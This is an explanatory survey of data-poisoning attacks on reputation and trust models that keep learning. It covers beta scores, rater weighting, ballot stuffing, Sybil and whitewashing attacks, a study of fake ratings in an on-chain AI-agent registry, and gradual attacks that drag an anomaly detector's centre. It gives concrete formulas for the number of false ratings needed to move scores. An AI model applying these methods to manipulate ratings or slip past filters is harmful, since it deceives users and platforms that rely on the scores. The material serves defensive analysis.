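# Poisoning attacks on reputation and trust models that keep learning, and the defences against them

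## How a reputation model learns, and what an adversary can change

A reputation system collects reports about how people, firms or machines have behaved and turns them into scores, which strangers use to decide whom to deal with. Auction sites such as eBay were the first websites to run one. Review sites, file-sharing networks and supply chains followed, and registries of AI agents now work similarly. The scores stand in for legal enforcement, which often costs more than a small sale is worth, but they depend on reports from people who may have something to gain. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) recounts how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and completing some honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase, although nothing in the ratings had suggested a fraud.

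An attestation is a recorded statement by one party about another's conduct or quality, such as a star rating, a vote or a signed feedback record. A reputation model is a rule or trained model that turns attestations and records of past dealings into a score. Most such models keep learning, in that each new attestation changes numbers that the model stores and will use again. Anyone who can submit attestations can therefore train the model. An adversary poisons a model by submitting data that it will learn from, in order to change its later outputs.

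### The path of one attestation

Suppose a buyer reports that a seller sent the wrong goods. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (Putra, Dedeoglu and colleagues, 2021) divides the system's response into four steps. First, the system gathers the report and anything it has observed directly. Second, it calculates a new score, either at once or at the next scheduled update. Third, it sends the score to the participants. Finally, an application acts on the score, perhaps by withdrawing a privilege from the seller or imposing a penalty.

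An attacker can interfere at several points along this path. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru's *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (2009) splits a reputation system into formulation, calculation and dissemination. Formulation is the mathematics of the score and the choice of its inputs. Calculation is the algorithm that computes the score, either on one central server or across many peers. Dissemination is the storage and delivery of the results. Even if every report is true, a dishonest peer can falsify a number during the calculation or change a score on its way to the reader.

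A poisoning attacker can make the software produce a wrong score without tampering, by submitting a report in the proper form that the software processes as designed. Poisoning therefore attacks the formulation, which, according to Hoffman and colleagues, sets the upper limit on how well the whole system can resist attack. The choice of inputs affects that resistance. A system that counts only praise is immune to slander, but its honest users cannot report a cheat who is promoting himself.

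### Two counts: the beta score

Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation score keeps two numbers for each seller: r, the amount of good feedback, and s, the amount of bad. The score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the expected value of a beta distribution, the standard statistical description of an unknown probability, after r successes and s failures. A seller with no history gets 1/2. A seller with seven good reports and one bad gets 8/10, or 0.8. The model learns from a new report by adding 1 to r or s, so a false report permanently changes one count for one seller.

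The effect of a false report depends on how much honest evidence the model already has. One false bad report lowers the score of the seller with seven good reports and one bad from 0.80 to 0.73. The score of a seller with a hundred good reports and no bad ones drops only from 0.990 to 0.981.

Adding up counts like this is sound only if the reports are independent. Jøsang and Ismail state this condition and also assume that participants cannot change the identities they log in under. One person with twenty accounts (Sybil identities) violates both assumptions, and the formula cannot detect it.

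The same paper adds a forgetting factor, λ, a number between 0 and 1. Before it records a new report, the model multiplies both old counts by λ. For a good report the update is

r ← λr + 1, s ← λs,

and for a bad one the added 1 goes to s instead. At λ = 1 nothing fades; at λ = 0 only the latest report counts. The state is still two numbers, but their sum can never exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 the model holds the equivalent of at most ten reports, however long the seller has traded. A spotless seller tops out at 11/12, about 0.92, and a single false bad report pulls that down to 0.83. The falsehood does at least wear off: after another 22 reports it carries less than a tenth of its original weight. Working software uses this rule. Code from Storj Labs (2022), a company whose storage network runs on other people's computers, updates the reputation of each computer in just this way, with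 successes and failures in place of customers' opinions.

### An average with learned rater weights

Both versions of the beta score, as described so far, give every reporter equal weight. Jøsang and Ismail proposed discounting each report by its sender's reputation, which works if honest traders are also honest witnesses. In *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, de Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007) estimate the witness's reliability separately, using only the ratings. A source's rater weight is the influence their method gives to that source's attestations.

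The procedure starts with equal weights and takes the weighted average of each item's ratings as its score. For each rater i, it then computes d_i, the average squared distance between the rater's ratings and the current scores of the same items. The rater's trust value becomes c − d_i, where c is a constant large enough to keep trust values from being negative. For each item, the new weights are its raters' trust values, rescaled to sum to one. The procedure recomputes the scores and distances with these weights and repeats until the values converge. De Kerchove and Van Dooren sketch a proof that they converge to a single answer. When c is small, raters who disagree with the scores lose much of their weight, and when c is very large, the scores approach the plain average.

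Suppose two honest raters give an item 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a dishonest one gives it 0.2. The plain average is 0.60. With c = 0.5, the procedure settles at about 0.66 and gives the dishonest rater 23 per cent of the weight instead of a third. If two of the three raters are dishonest, the plain average is 0.40 and the procedure settles at 0.34, further from the truth, because it gives extra weight to the majority and the honest rater is now the outlier. Jose Such (2013), in *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*, makes the general point that methods that judge ratings by their statistical pattern usually assume that unfair ratings are in the minority, and can do harm where they are not.

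This learner stores the ratings and the trust values. A false rating changes the item's score, which changes the other raters' distances from that score and therefore their trust values. Those trust values then affect the scores of every other item these people rate. When ratings keep arriving, de Kerchove and Van Dooren suggest starting each round from the previous trust values and running only a few repetitions. An old distortion can then carry over into the next round.

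The weights do help against crude attackers. De Kerchove and Van Dooren took 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users and added 237 spammers, a fifth of all raters, who gave every film the lowest mark except a favourite, which got the highest. The spammers changed the films' scores by a total of 638 under plain averaging and 267 under the weighted rule. De Kerchove and Van Dooren call this behaviour "somewhat naive" and warn of a cheat who rates honestly until he has earned some weight.

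### A trained model

A platform can also train a model to predict, from the features of an account or a sale, whether a transaction will go well. Let x be the list of features (the age of the account, its dispute rate, the price) and let y be +1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. The model stores a list of coefficients θ, one per feature. Online gradient descent changes them by a small step after every example:

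θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ, x, y).

Here ℓ is a loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was; ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest; and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, work with logistic loss, for which the rule becomes

θ ← θ + η · y · x / (1 + exp(y θ·x)),

with θ·x for the sum of each coefficient times its feature. The denominator is large when the model already expected the outcome, so expected outcomes barely move it. When the outcome contradicts a confident prediction the denominator is close to 1 and the step is close to its maximum. A false bad report about an account that the model rates highly is thus about the most effective single lie available, and larger feature values make it more effective still.

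The model applies the same stored coefficients to every seller. A false bad report about one new account therefore shifts the coefficient on account age, which changes the scores of all new accounts, including those nobody has reported.

Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, also note that one altered example influences every later set of coefficients, since each step starts from the result of the previous one. The order of the data therefore matters, and an attacker can gain by choosing when to attack. In their experiments, attackers who exploited the order did significantly better than those who ignored it. Learners whose learning rate η shrank quickly were more vulnerable, plausibly because later updates were too small for honest data to undo early damage. Both papers study general classifiers rather than reputation models, so their account of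 the update rule and its weaknesses carries over, but their measured error rates do not.

### The adversary

The adversary considered here can add records but cannot edit or delete old ones. This assumption favours the defender, but it is realistic in many systems because signatures and append-only ledgers make old entries very hard to alter. These protections do not ensure that new entries are true. Putra and colleagues favour blockchains for storing this kind of evidence, but say that a blockchain alone cannot establish trust in the data itself.

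Researchers who study poisoning usually assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the update rule, the model's current state and any defence in place, and designs the attack to get past that defence (an adaptive attacker). Wang and Chaudhuri justify this assumption by arguing that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that attackers can often reconstruct a system's settings from outside. Attackers don't need to reconstruct anything when a reputation model runs on a public ledger, because anyone can read both the formula and the reports.

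Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of attacker. A "semi-online" attacker sees the entire data stream in advance, can insert examples anywhere and cares only about the final model. A "fully-online" attacker sees only past data, can insert examples only at preset moments and wants the model to do badly throughout. Marketplaces resemble the fully-online case more closely, because people act on the scores every day.

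The corruption fraction is the share of the incoming data that the adversary controls, so K false reports among n honest ones give a fraction of K/(n + K). The figure means little without a stated denominator. Ten false reports in a marketplace with 100,000 honest ones are about one in ten thousand of all reports. If all ten concern a new seller with five honest reviews, they are two thirds of the evidence about that seller. Forgetting has a similar effect over time. With λ = 0.9, seven consecutive false reports after a hundred honest ones make up 6.5 per cent of the history but 52 per cent of the weight in the stored counts.

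Adversaries also have different goals. Some promote a target, most often themselves, either alone or with accomplices who submit false praise (ballot stuffing). Some demote a target, such as a competitor. Others want to degrade all the scores until nobody can rely on them, which Wang and Chaudhuri would class as sabotage rather than profit-seeking. Sabotaging the beta score is laborious because each seller has separate counts, which the attacker must corrupt one by one. It is easier to sabotage a trained model whose coefficients are shared across sellers.

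### Poisoning and evasion

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, separates attacks on a model's training from attacks on a model already in use. Poisoning is an attack on training. In an evasion attack, which targets a model in use, the adversary changes the model's input but not the model itself. For example, a fraudulent seller who learns that a fixed model marks down accounts younger than thirty days can wait until the account is thirty days old. This doesn't affect the next seller's score, because the model hasn't changed. Poisoning alters the model's counts, weights or coefficients, and these changes continue to distort people's scores after the adversary has left.

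A platform whose model updates continuously scores each sale and then learns from it. One well-crafted sale may therefore deceive the current model and also poison later versions.

### Why not stop learning

Freezing the model would prevent poisoning, but the scores would soon be out of date. Jøsang and Ismail introduced forgetting because people change how they behave. If scores were frozen, a seller who earned 0.99 last year could cheat every customer this year and keep the 0.99, while newcomers would have no record at all. Honest participants would suffer too. Hoffman and colleagues mention peers who look unreliable only because of a temporary network fault, and a score frozen at that point would stay low. Freezing only the coefficients of a trained model gives limited protection, because features such as a dispute rate still change as new reports arrive.

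A reputation model has to respond when conduct changes, but it receives the same numbers whether the conduct has changed or someone is lying about it. If a seller with a hundred good reports starts to cheat, it takes a hundred bad reports to bring the beta score down to 0.5 without forgetting. With forgetting at λ = 0.9, seven are enough to push it below 0.5. Slanderers need the same seven to do this to an honest seller with the same record. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones give a score of 0.5 without forgetting and about 0.14 with λ = 0.9. The lower score is a better estimate only if the last 25 reports are honest. Hoffman and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, and add that slanderers' reports may be hard to tell from deserved criticism if the slanderers behave well in every other respect.

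### Breakdown point

The standard statistical measure of how much bad data an estimation rule can tolerate is its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that lets an adversary move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and a simpler version for finite samples to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s.

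Suppose ten users report that a server answers in 100 milliseconds, and an eleventh falsely reports a million. The mean rises to 91,000 milliseconds, and a larger false report could raise it without limit. One report is enough to do this in a sample of any size, so the mean's breakdown point, the fraction of reports an adversary must control to move the estimate without limit, approaches zero as the sample grows. The median, the middle value once the reports are in order, stays at 100. The adversary needs about half the reports to move it without limit.

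*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of notes from MIT, proves that no estimate can have a breakdown point above one half if it shifts by the same amount when all its data shift. The proof uses a data set in which one half fits one truth and the other half fits a truth far away. Either half could be the honest one, and the data don't show which.

Most ratings use a bounded scale. A score between one and five stars cannot move arbitrarily far, so strictly by the definition it never breaks down, even if every report is false. The useful measure in practice is how far a given corruption fraction can move the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean moves by at most the corruption fraction. For example, if a tenth of the ratings are false zeros, an honest mean of 0.80 becomes 0.72. The beta score without forgetting behaves in much the same way,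 because it is the mean of the actual reports and two imaginary ones, one good and one bad.

The median can do worse than the mean here, despite its high breakdown point. If 55 honest buyers give a product five stars and 45 give it one, the median is five and the mean is 3.2. Adding eleven false one-star ratings, about a tenth of the new total, lowers the mean to 2.98 and the median to one.

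## False ratings and fake identities

The simplest way to poison a reputation model is to send it false ratings. The standard attacks differ mainly in what ratings the attacker sends and which accounts the attacker uses to send them.

### Four basic attacks

Buhnova (2022), in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, defines ballot stuffing as a group giving good recommendations to raise a bad participant's standing. Under the beta score, a seller with two good reports and six bad ones scores 3/10, or 0.30. If ten accomplices each falsely report a good sale, the score rises to 13/20, or 0.65, and the seller looks safer than a newcomer, who starts at 0.50. Buhnova uses the term self-promotion for participants who praise themselves.

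Bad-mouthing means giving a participant falsely low ratings. Five false bad reports lower the score of a seller with seven good reports and one bad report from 0.80 to 0.53. Bad-mouthing usually changes a score faster than false praise does, because most honest scores are already high and can fall further than they can rise. Adding a rating v to n ratings with average m moves the average by (v − m)/(n + 1). If the average is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a false rating of 0 moves it nine times as far as a false rating of 1.

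Both attacks need many raters, but one person can supply them all by opening fake accounts, called Sybil identities after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The extra accounts get round limits such as one rating per customer. Suppose a shop counts one rating per account, and a product has twenty honest ratings that average 4.0 stars. A rival with one account can lower the average to 3.86 by leaving a one-star rating. With twenty accounts, it can lower the average to 2.5. The damage depends mostly on the price of an account and on whether a stranger's rating counts as much as anyone else's.

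In whitewashing, a participant with a bad record leaves and returns under a new name, without needing any false ratings. A seller with three good reports and 27 bad ones has a beta score of 0.125, while a new account starts at 0.5. Whitewashing works wherever a newcomer scores better than a known cheat. A very low starting score would prevent it but would also disadvantage honest newcomers, who, as Buhnova notes, may already struggle to earn enough trust to take part fully. A cheat can also combine whitewashing with a Sybil attack. A new account praised by five Sybil accounts reaches 6/7, or 0.86, without making a sale.

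### How many false ratings it takes

Many sites publish the plain average of a participant's ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a public registry where anyone can rate AI agents, and derives two formulas for the effort needed to move such an average.

Suppose an agent has n honest ratings with average m, which add up to nm. An attacker adds one rating, v, and the average becomes (nm + v)/(n + 1). To hit a target t, the attacker sets this equal to t and solves for v:

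v = (n + 1)t − nm.

If the agent has 20 ratings averaging 80 and the attacker wants to raise the average to 90, a single rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290 is enough. A rating of −1,600 would bring the average to zero. The attack works only if the software accepts numbers outside the normal scale. If it does, a long honest record gives little protection, because a larger number is no harder to submit.

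Now suppose the software caps ratings at V. The attacker's best choice is to submit some number k of ratings at the cap, which makes the average (nm + kV)/(n + k). For this to be at least t, k(V − t) must be at least n(t − m), so the attacker needs

k = n(t − m)/(V − t), rounded up.

If n = 20 honest ratings average m = 80 and the maximum rating is V = 100, raising the average to t = 90 takes 20 × 10/10 = 20 false ratings of 100, a corruption fraction of one half. Raising it to 95 takes 60 false ratings. The average can't reach 100, because it still includes the honest ratings.

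Lowering this agent's score takes far fewer false ratings than raising it. If the lowest possible rating is zero, the same algebra gives n(m − t)/t, so a drop from 80 to 70 takes three false ratings, whereas a ten-point rise takes twenty.

A cap therefore protects the score of an agent with a long record against falsely high ratings, but less well against falsely low ones. It does little against either for an agent with a short record. If an agent has two ratings averaging 85, for example, one more rating of 100 raises the average to 90.

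### A registry where anyone can rate an AI agent

The registry that Xiong and colleagues studied follows the ERC-8004 standard and is meant to let AI agents from different organisations find and assess one another before they do business. It opened on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, about four days later. One part gives each agent an identity and another records ratings. A third part, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on these blockchains. The study covers every registration and rating up to 13 May 2026, by which time there were 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

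Any account may rate an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators, but an owner can get round this by opening another account. Raters put down no deposit and need never have dealt with the agent. A rating can be any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸ and carries free-text labels for what it measures. The built-in summary returns a plain mean, and whoever requests it must choose which raters to include. The standard warns that an average over all raters is open to Sybil attack. Outside services are meant to work out which raters deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that this layer of services did not yet exist.

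| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers with a Sybil flag | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
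| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The single-rating formula applies here with almost no limit on the size of the rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Xiong and colleagues calculated this but did not try it. They found 764 ratings above 100 and 20 below zero, all on Base, but these don't look like attacks. Of the ratings above 100, 730 are labelled "revenues" and appear to record an agent's earnings in dollars.

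As those earnings figures show, ratings can mislead even without an attacker. Raters use the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and sums of money, so an honest 4 out of 5 can lower an average as much as a slanderous 4 out of 100. Using only ratings with the same label does not solve this, because the standard sets no scale for a label. Among Ethereum ratings labelled "review", the median is 4 and the middle half run from 4 to 86, evidently because some people rate out of 5 and others out of 100.

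Capping ratings at 100 would give only limited protection, because most agents have few ratings. Rated agents have an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues applied the capped formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one maximum rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

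The median attack therefore costs as much as one rating, which is only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median agent on Base with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments. An attacker who captured all of that would make 259 times the cost of the attack, but the ratio is large because the fee is tiny. Actual income was probably higher, as the study had to leave out payments that it could not assign to a single agent, but these were small markets in May 2026.

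### Ratings without evidence of a deal

A rater can attach a file that shows a payment or identifies a task. On any of the three blockchains, at most 0.6 per cent of ratings included proof of payment, and at most 1.2 per cent included a task reference.

Honest customers might not bother with the paperwork, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents on this network usually take. This is an authorised transfer of USDC, a digital dollar. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had made one, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the ratings. The test is generous because a payment to anybody counts, but it would miss customers who used a free service or paid by other means. It therefore shows that most ratings have no payment of this type behind them, though the reviewers may still have interacted with the agents they rated.

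The agents themselves provide more direct evidence. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file at the end of the study, so the registry gave customers no address at which to reach them.

### Finding fake reviewers by their first funder

A new blockchain account can normally do nothing until someone sends it coins to pay its fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first sent it coins, then traced that account's first funder, and so on back to a common root. They treated reviewers with the same root as one suspected group and joined groups across the three blockchains. They ignored funders that were smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) because they regarded these as shared infrastructure.

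This method would catch an operator who funds fifty accounts from one source, but it may also link the accounts of strangers. A cryptocurrency exchange typically pays out withdrawals from a few large accounts, so two customers who have never met can easily have the same first funder. Leaving out smart contracts doesn't solve this, because the exchange's accounts are usually ordinary ones. Tracing the money back several steps links even more unrelated people. If a company buys coins on an exchange and uses them to set up accounts for its staff, those accounts trace back to the same source as those of the exchange's other customers.

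The study gives no error rate for the flag. The flag can also miss fake accounts, since a careful attacker can fund each one from a different source. The figures of 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 per cent are best read as the share of reviewers whose first money came from a common root. The share who are fake could be lower or higher.

The larger groups behaved in ways that make coordination hard to doubt. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. Nearly three quarters of the group's scores were exactly 70, and 6,295 of its ratings arrived within 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89 per cent of the scores were 100. On Base, where Xiong and colleagues traced some smart-contract funding back to the person operating the contract, one operator had funded 80 accounts.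 Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never acted again.

Coordinated ratings are not always deceptive, however. Someone buying ratings to make an agent look good would not buy thousands of 70s. A service that automatically tests agents and posts the results from several accounts would produce a similar pattern, and an earlier version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, expressly allowed for "watch tower" services that rate the same agent repeatedly. The accounts on Base that rated ten agents and then stopped are harder to explain innocently.

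On Base, 770 ratings came with a proof of payment, and 92.6 per cent of these were from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a self-declared proof means little, because the registry never checks it. However, 669 of the 770 proofs contain a payment number that can be traced to a real transfer. All but one of these transfers went into an escrow account that many agents share. Some of the flagged reviewers may therefore have been paying customers, but they may equally have been operators who hired their own agents. The shared escrow account makes it very hard to tell which.

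### What was left

Xiong and colleagues then deleted all ratings from flagged reviewers and recalculated the scores. Most rated agents had no ratings left, and therefore no score. This was true of 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 3,356 of 4,310 on BNB Smart Chain, and 247 of 1,559 on Ethereum.

Among agents that still had at least one rating after the flagged ones were removed, the effect of the flagged ratings differed between blockchains. On Ethereum they had raised the median score by 11.0 points, which is consistent with ballot stuffing. They were also most common there among agents that somebody might hire. Of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81 per cent had at least one flagged rating, compared with 9 per cent of those with no file. On BNB Smart Chain the flagged ratings had lowered the median score by 9.1 points. This may not be slander, because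 many automatic ratings of 70 would lower the score of any agent whose other ratings are higher. On Base the median change was close to zero.

If the flag is wrong about many reviewers, much of the deleted feedback was honest. But there was little evidence even before the deletion. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David), a separate analysis of Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, found that 95 per cent of registered agents had no clients. Of the 1,652 that had any, 1,473 had exactly one. Ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback, and agents rarely rated one another.

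Xiong and colleagues showed how ratings reached the registry but did not measure harm. They left open for later work whether anyone chose a worse agent or lost money as a result.

### Recommendations, and the rules that went missing

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations, and did not build or test any of them:

- The standard should define a test for whether an agent is live, and search tools should hide agents that fail it and give them no reputation.
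- Each label should have a fixed unit, range and direction, which the software enforces, and one label should serve as the overall rating.
- The summary should use a median or trimmed mean, keep values within the label's range, limit what one reviewer can contribute, and give more weight to scores backed by many distinct reviewers with evidence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
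- A rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too much at first, the summary should at least count backed and unbacked ratings separately.
- The cost of a rating should rise with its influence, for instance through a deposit that a dishonest rater forfeits.
- The standard should supply a Sybil filter that groups reviewers by funding or verified identity, caps each group's influence, and extends the ban on self-rating to all accounts in the owner's funding group.

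Enforcing a range for ratings would prevent attacks that use a single enormous rating, and would barely affect honest users. The capped formula would still apply, and the remaining proposals either reduce k or make each false rating more expensive. The funding filter poses the greatest risk to honest users. If thousands of customers of one exchange count as a single group, a cap on the group leaves each of them with almost no influence.

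Earlier versions of the standard were stricter. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when accepting the task. The later text that mentioned watch towers also required a signed authorisation and kept scores between 0 and 100. The contract that Xiong and colleagues examined had neither rule. According to a developers' guide, *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, the open-ended number appears in the January 2026 specification.

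Authorisation would have kept people from bad-mouthing an agent they had never used, and the 0–100 limit would have ruled out a rating of −155,000. Neither would have stopped ballot stuffing, because an agent can authorise its own Sybil accounts. Ethereum acknowledged in a note at the time that pre-authorisation "only partially mitigates spam". Authorisation also lets an agent refuse ratings from likely critics.

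Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the standard's proposers and took account of the reply, but it is unclear whether the registry's rules have changed since May 2026. *ERC-8259*, a related draft for a different registry, lists Sybil inflation among its threats, and its developers are discussing deposits that cheaters would lose. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) describes two more related drafts from October, one on group decisions and one on how agents point to their skills, tasks and identities.

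The registry has since grown, but most agents' records are still thin. Around the start of December 2026, the *Rating changes* dashboard on ASPERN, a data website, counted 911,582 ratings and attributed 34 per cent of them to ten accounts. Of 236,802 rated agents, 92 per cent had exactly one rater. These are the website's own unverified counts, and they may cover more blockchains than the May study did.

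### Fake reviews on Amazon

Economists have measured the effects of false ratings more fully in ordinary shopping. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A recruit bought the product on Amazon, left a five-star review and then got a refund from the seller. Because the economists watched the recruitment, they did not have to guess from account patterns which products had paid reviews.

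While sellers were recruiting reviewers, their products' average ratings and numbers of reviews rose, but the gains were short-lived. To separate the effect of the bought reviews on sales from that of sellers' other actions, the economists used a brief period when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. They concluded that the manipulation had a large causal effect on sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that many customers had bought products that were worse than the ratings had led them to expect.

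Requiring proof of a transaction would not have caught the false reviews in the Amazon scheme, because each recruit had really bought the product. The requirement does make false reviews more expensive, since the seller gives away a product for each one, whereas a false rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

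## Gradual and timed attacks on models that keep updating

The number of false reports an attacker needs depends heavily on how quickly the model discounts older honest ones. Suppose a seller has 1,000 good reports and no bad ones. If the beta score gives every report equal weight, however old, an attacker needs 1,001 false bad reports to push the score below 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the attacker needs seven.

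The earlier seller with only a hundred good reports also fell below 0.5 after seven false bad reports, because forgetting limits both sellers' stored count of good reports to 10. Each false report multiplies that count by 0.9 and adds the lost weight to the count of bad reports. After k false reports the good count is 10 × 0.9^k, and the score drops below 0.5 as soon as 0.9^k does, which happens at k = 7, when the score is 0.48. With λ = 0.99 the model holds the equivalent of up to 100 reports, and the attacker needs 69 false reports.

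If the attacker stops after seven false reports, thirteen honest positive reports bring the score back above 0.8. To keep the average score below 0.5 indefinitely, the attacker would have to supply more than half of all new reports about the seller. But a short attack may be enough if it comes just before an important decision, such as a large buyer's choice of supplier.

### Dragging a running average

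Seven terrible reports in a row look odd, and a platform might ignore any report far from the current average. A patient attacker can get past such a filter with reports that are each only slightly wrong. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how far this kind of attack can move the average in a simple learner that security software uses to spot intrusions. The learner stores the average of n data points, called the centre, and accepts a new point only if it lies within distance r of the centre. It updates the centre with the points it accepts.

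The attacker wants the learner to accept a malicious input that lies outside the accepted region. The attacker knows where the centre is and can only add points. In the greedy attack, the attacker draws a line from the centre to the malicious input and places a point where the line crosses the edge of the accepted region. No other acceptable point would move the centre further towards the malicious input. The learner accepts the point, and the centre and the accepted region both move slightly in that direction. The attacker repeats this at each new edge until the region includes the malicious input.

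How fast this works depends on what the learner throws away. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, measured in units of r. If the learner keeps everything, the first false point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1), the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i false points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The steps shrink because each new point is added to a larger set. Rearranging the formula shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move the centre by D, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance.

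Now suppose the learner always holds the weight of exactly n points. The simplest way to make room for a new point x is to discard one copy of the centre c itself:

c ← c + (x − c)/n.

The greedy attacker always places x at distance r from the centre. Each point moves the centre by r/n, so after i points it has moved D = i/n radii. The number of points the attacker needs now grows only in proportion to the distance. The update multiplies the old centre by 1 − 1/n, which acts as a forgetting factor λ. For a window of ten points, λ = 0.9.

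Imagine a product with 100 ratings that average 80 out of 100, on a site that ignores any rating more than 10 points from the average. The attacker submits a 70, then a 69.9, and keeps going. If no honest ratings arrive in the meantime, the attack takes this many false ratings:

| Target average | D | Fixed window of 100 | Unlimited memory (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 100 | 172 |
| 60 | 2 | 200 | 639 |
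| 30 | 5 | 500 | 14,742 |

Unlimited memory is much safer, but it stops the learner from adapting to honest changes. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, since doubling the window size n doubles the effort an attack requires.

Discarding the oldest point or a random one to make room for a new point gives essentially the same result as discarding the centre. Another rule discards the stored point most similar to the new one, which should keep the sample varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still advanced in a straight line under this rule, and it went faster when the data had more features. With many features, the rule was even less secure than discarding the centre.

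### The ceiling when honest data keep arriving

So far the attacker has supplied all the new data. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a fraction v of it and honest users supply the rest. Assume for now that the learner accepts every honest point, and that the average of the honest points is the centre's starting position.

In units of r, a false point moves the centre forward by 1/n. An honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, because the centre has drifted a distance D away from the honest average. The expected change per new point is therefore

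v/n − (1 − v)D/n.

The attack stalls when the two terms are equal, which gives

D = v/(1 − v).

An attacker who supplies 10 per cent of the data can move the centre by at most 0.11 of the radius on average, however long the attack lasts. For the product above, that limit is 1.1 points. Without the filter, the same share of false zeros would lower the average by 8 points.

The ceiling does not depend on the window length n, which affects only how fast the centre approaches it. The centre covers half the distance to the ceiling after roughly 0.69n/(1 − v) new points, or about 77 ratings in this example, so a shorter window makes the attack faster.

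The derivation's weakness is its assumption that the learner accepts every honest point. An honest rating of 90 passes the filter while the average is 80, but fails once the average slips to 79.9. As the learner rejects more honest points on the side the centre is moving away from, it loses the data that would have pulled the centre back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. If the learner rejects enough of these points, the centre can drift out of control.

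Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard against this. The system tracks its false-alarm rate, the share of honest points that it rejects. If the rate exceeds a limit α, the system restores a safe earlier state and temporarily stops learning. The ceiling on the expected displacement then becomes

(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

When α = 0, this reduces to v/(1 − v) again. For an attacker with 15 per cent of the data, a limit of half a per cent raises the ceiling only from 0.176 to 0.182. The proof also assumes that honest data are spread symmetrically around their average, but ratings often aren't.

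The system can measure false alarms only on points it knows to be honest. Kloft and Laskov propose holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. This delay would help a reputation platform only if the platform could also verify some of the reports. An attacker who wants to stop the model from learning could also trigger the safeguard on purpose. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send junk data to cause false alarms, but leave them out of their analysis.

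### A test on real web traffic

To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 harmless web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types generated with Metasploit, a security testing tool. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data, and the learner discarded the stored point nearest to each new one. The learner started with 250 harmless requests. For each of the 20 types of attack, the attacker had to replace at most 35 per cent of these (fewer than 90) before the learner accepted the malicious request. The attack moved at about half the theoretical speed for a learner that discards the centre. Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to the approximations they needed to turn ideal attack points into valid web requests.

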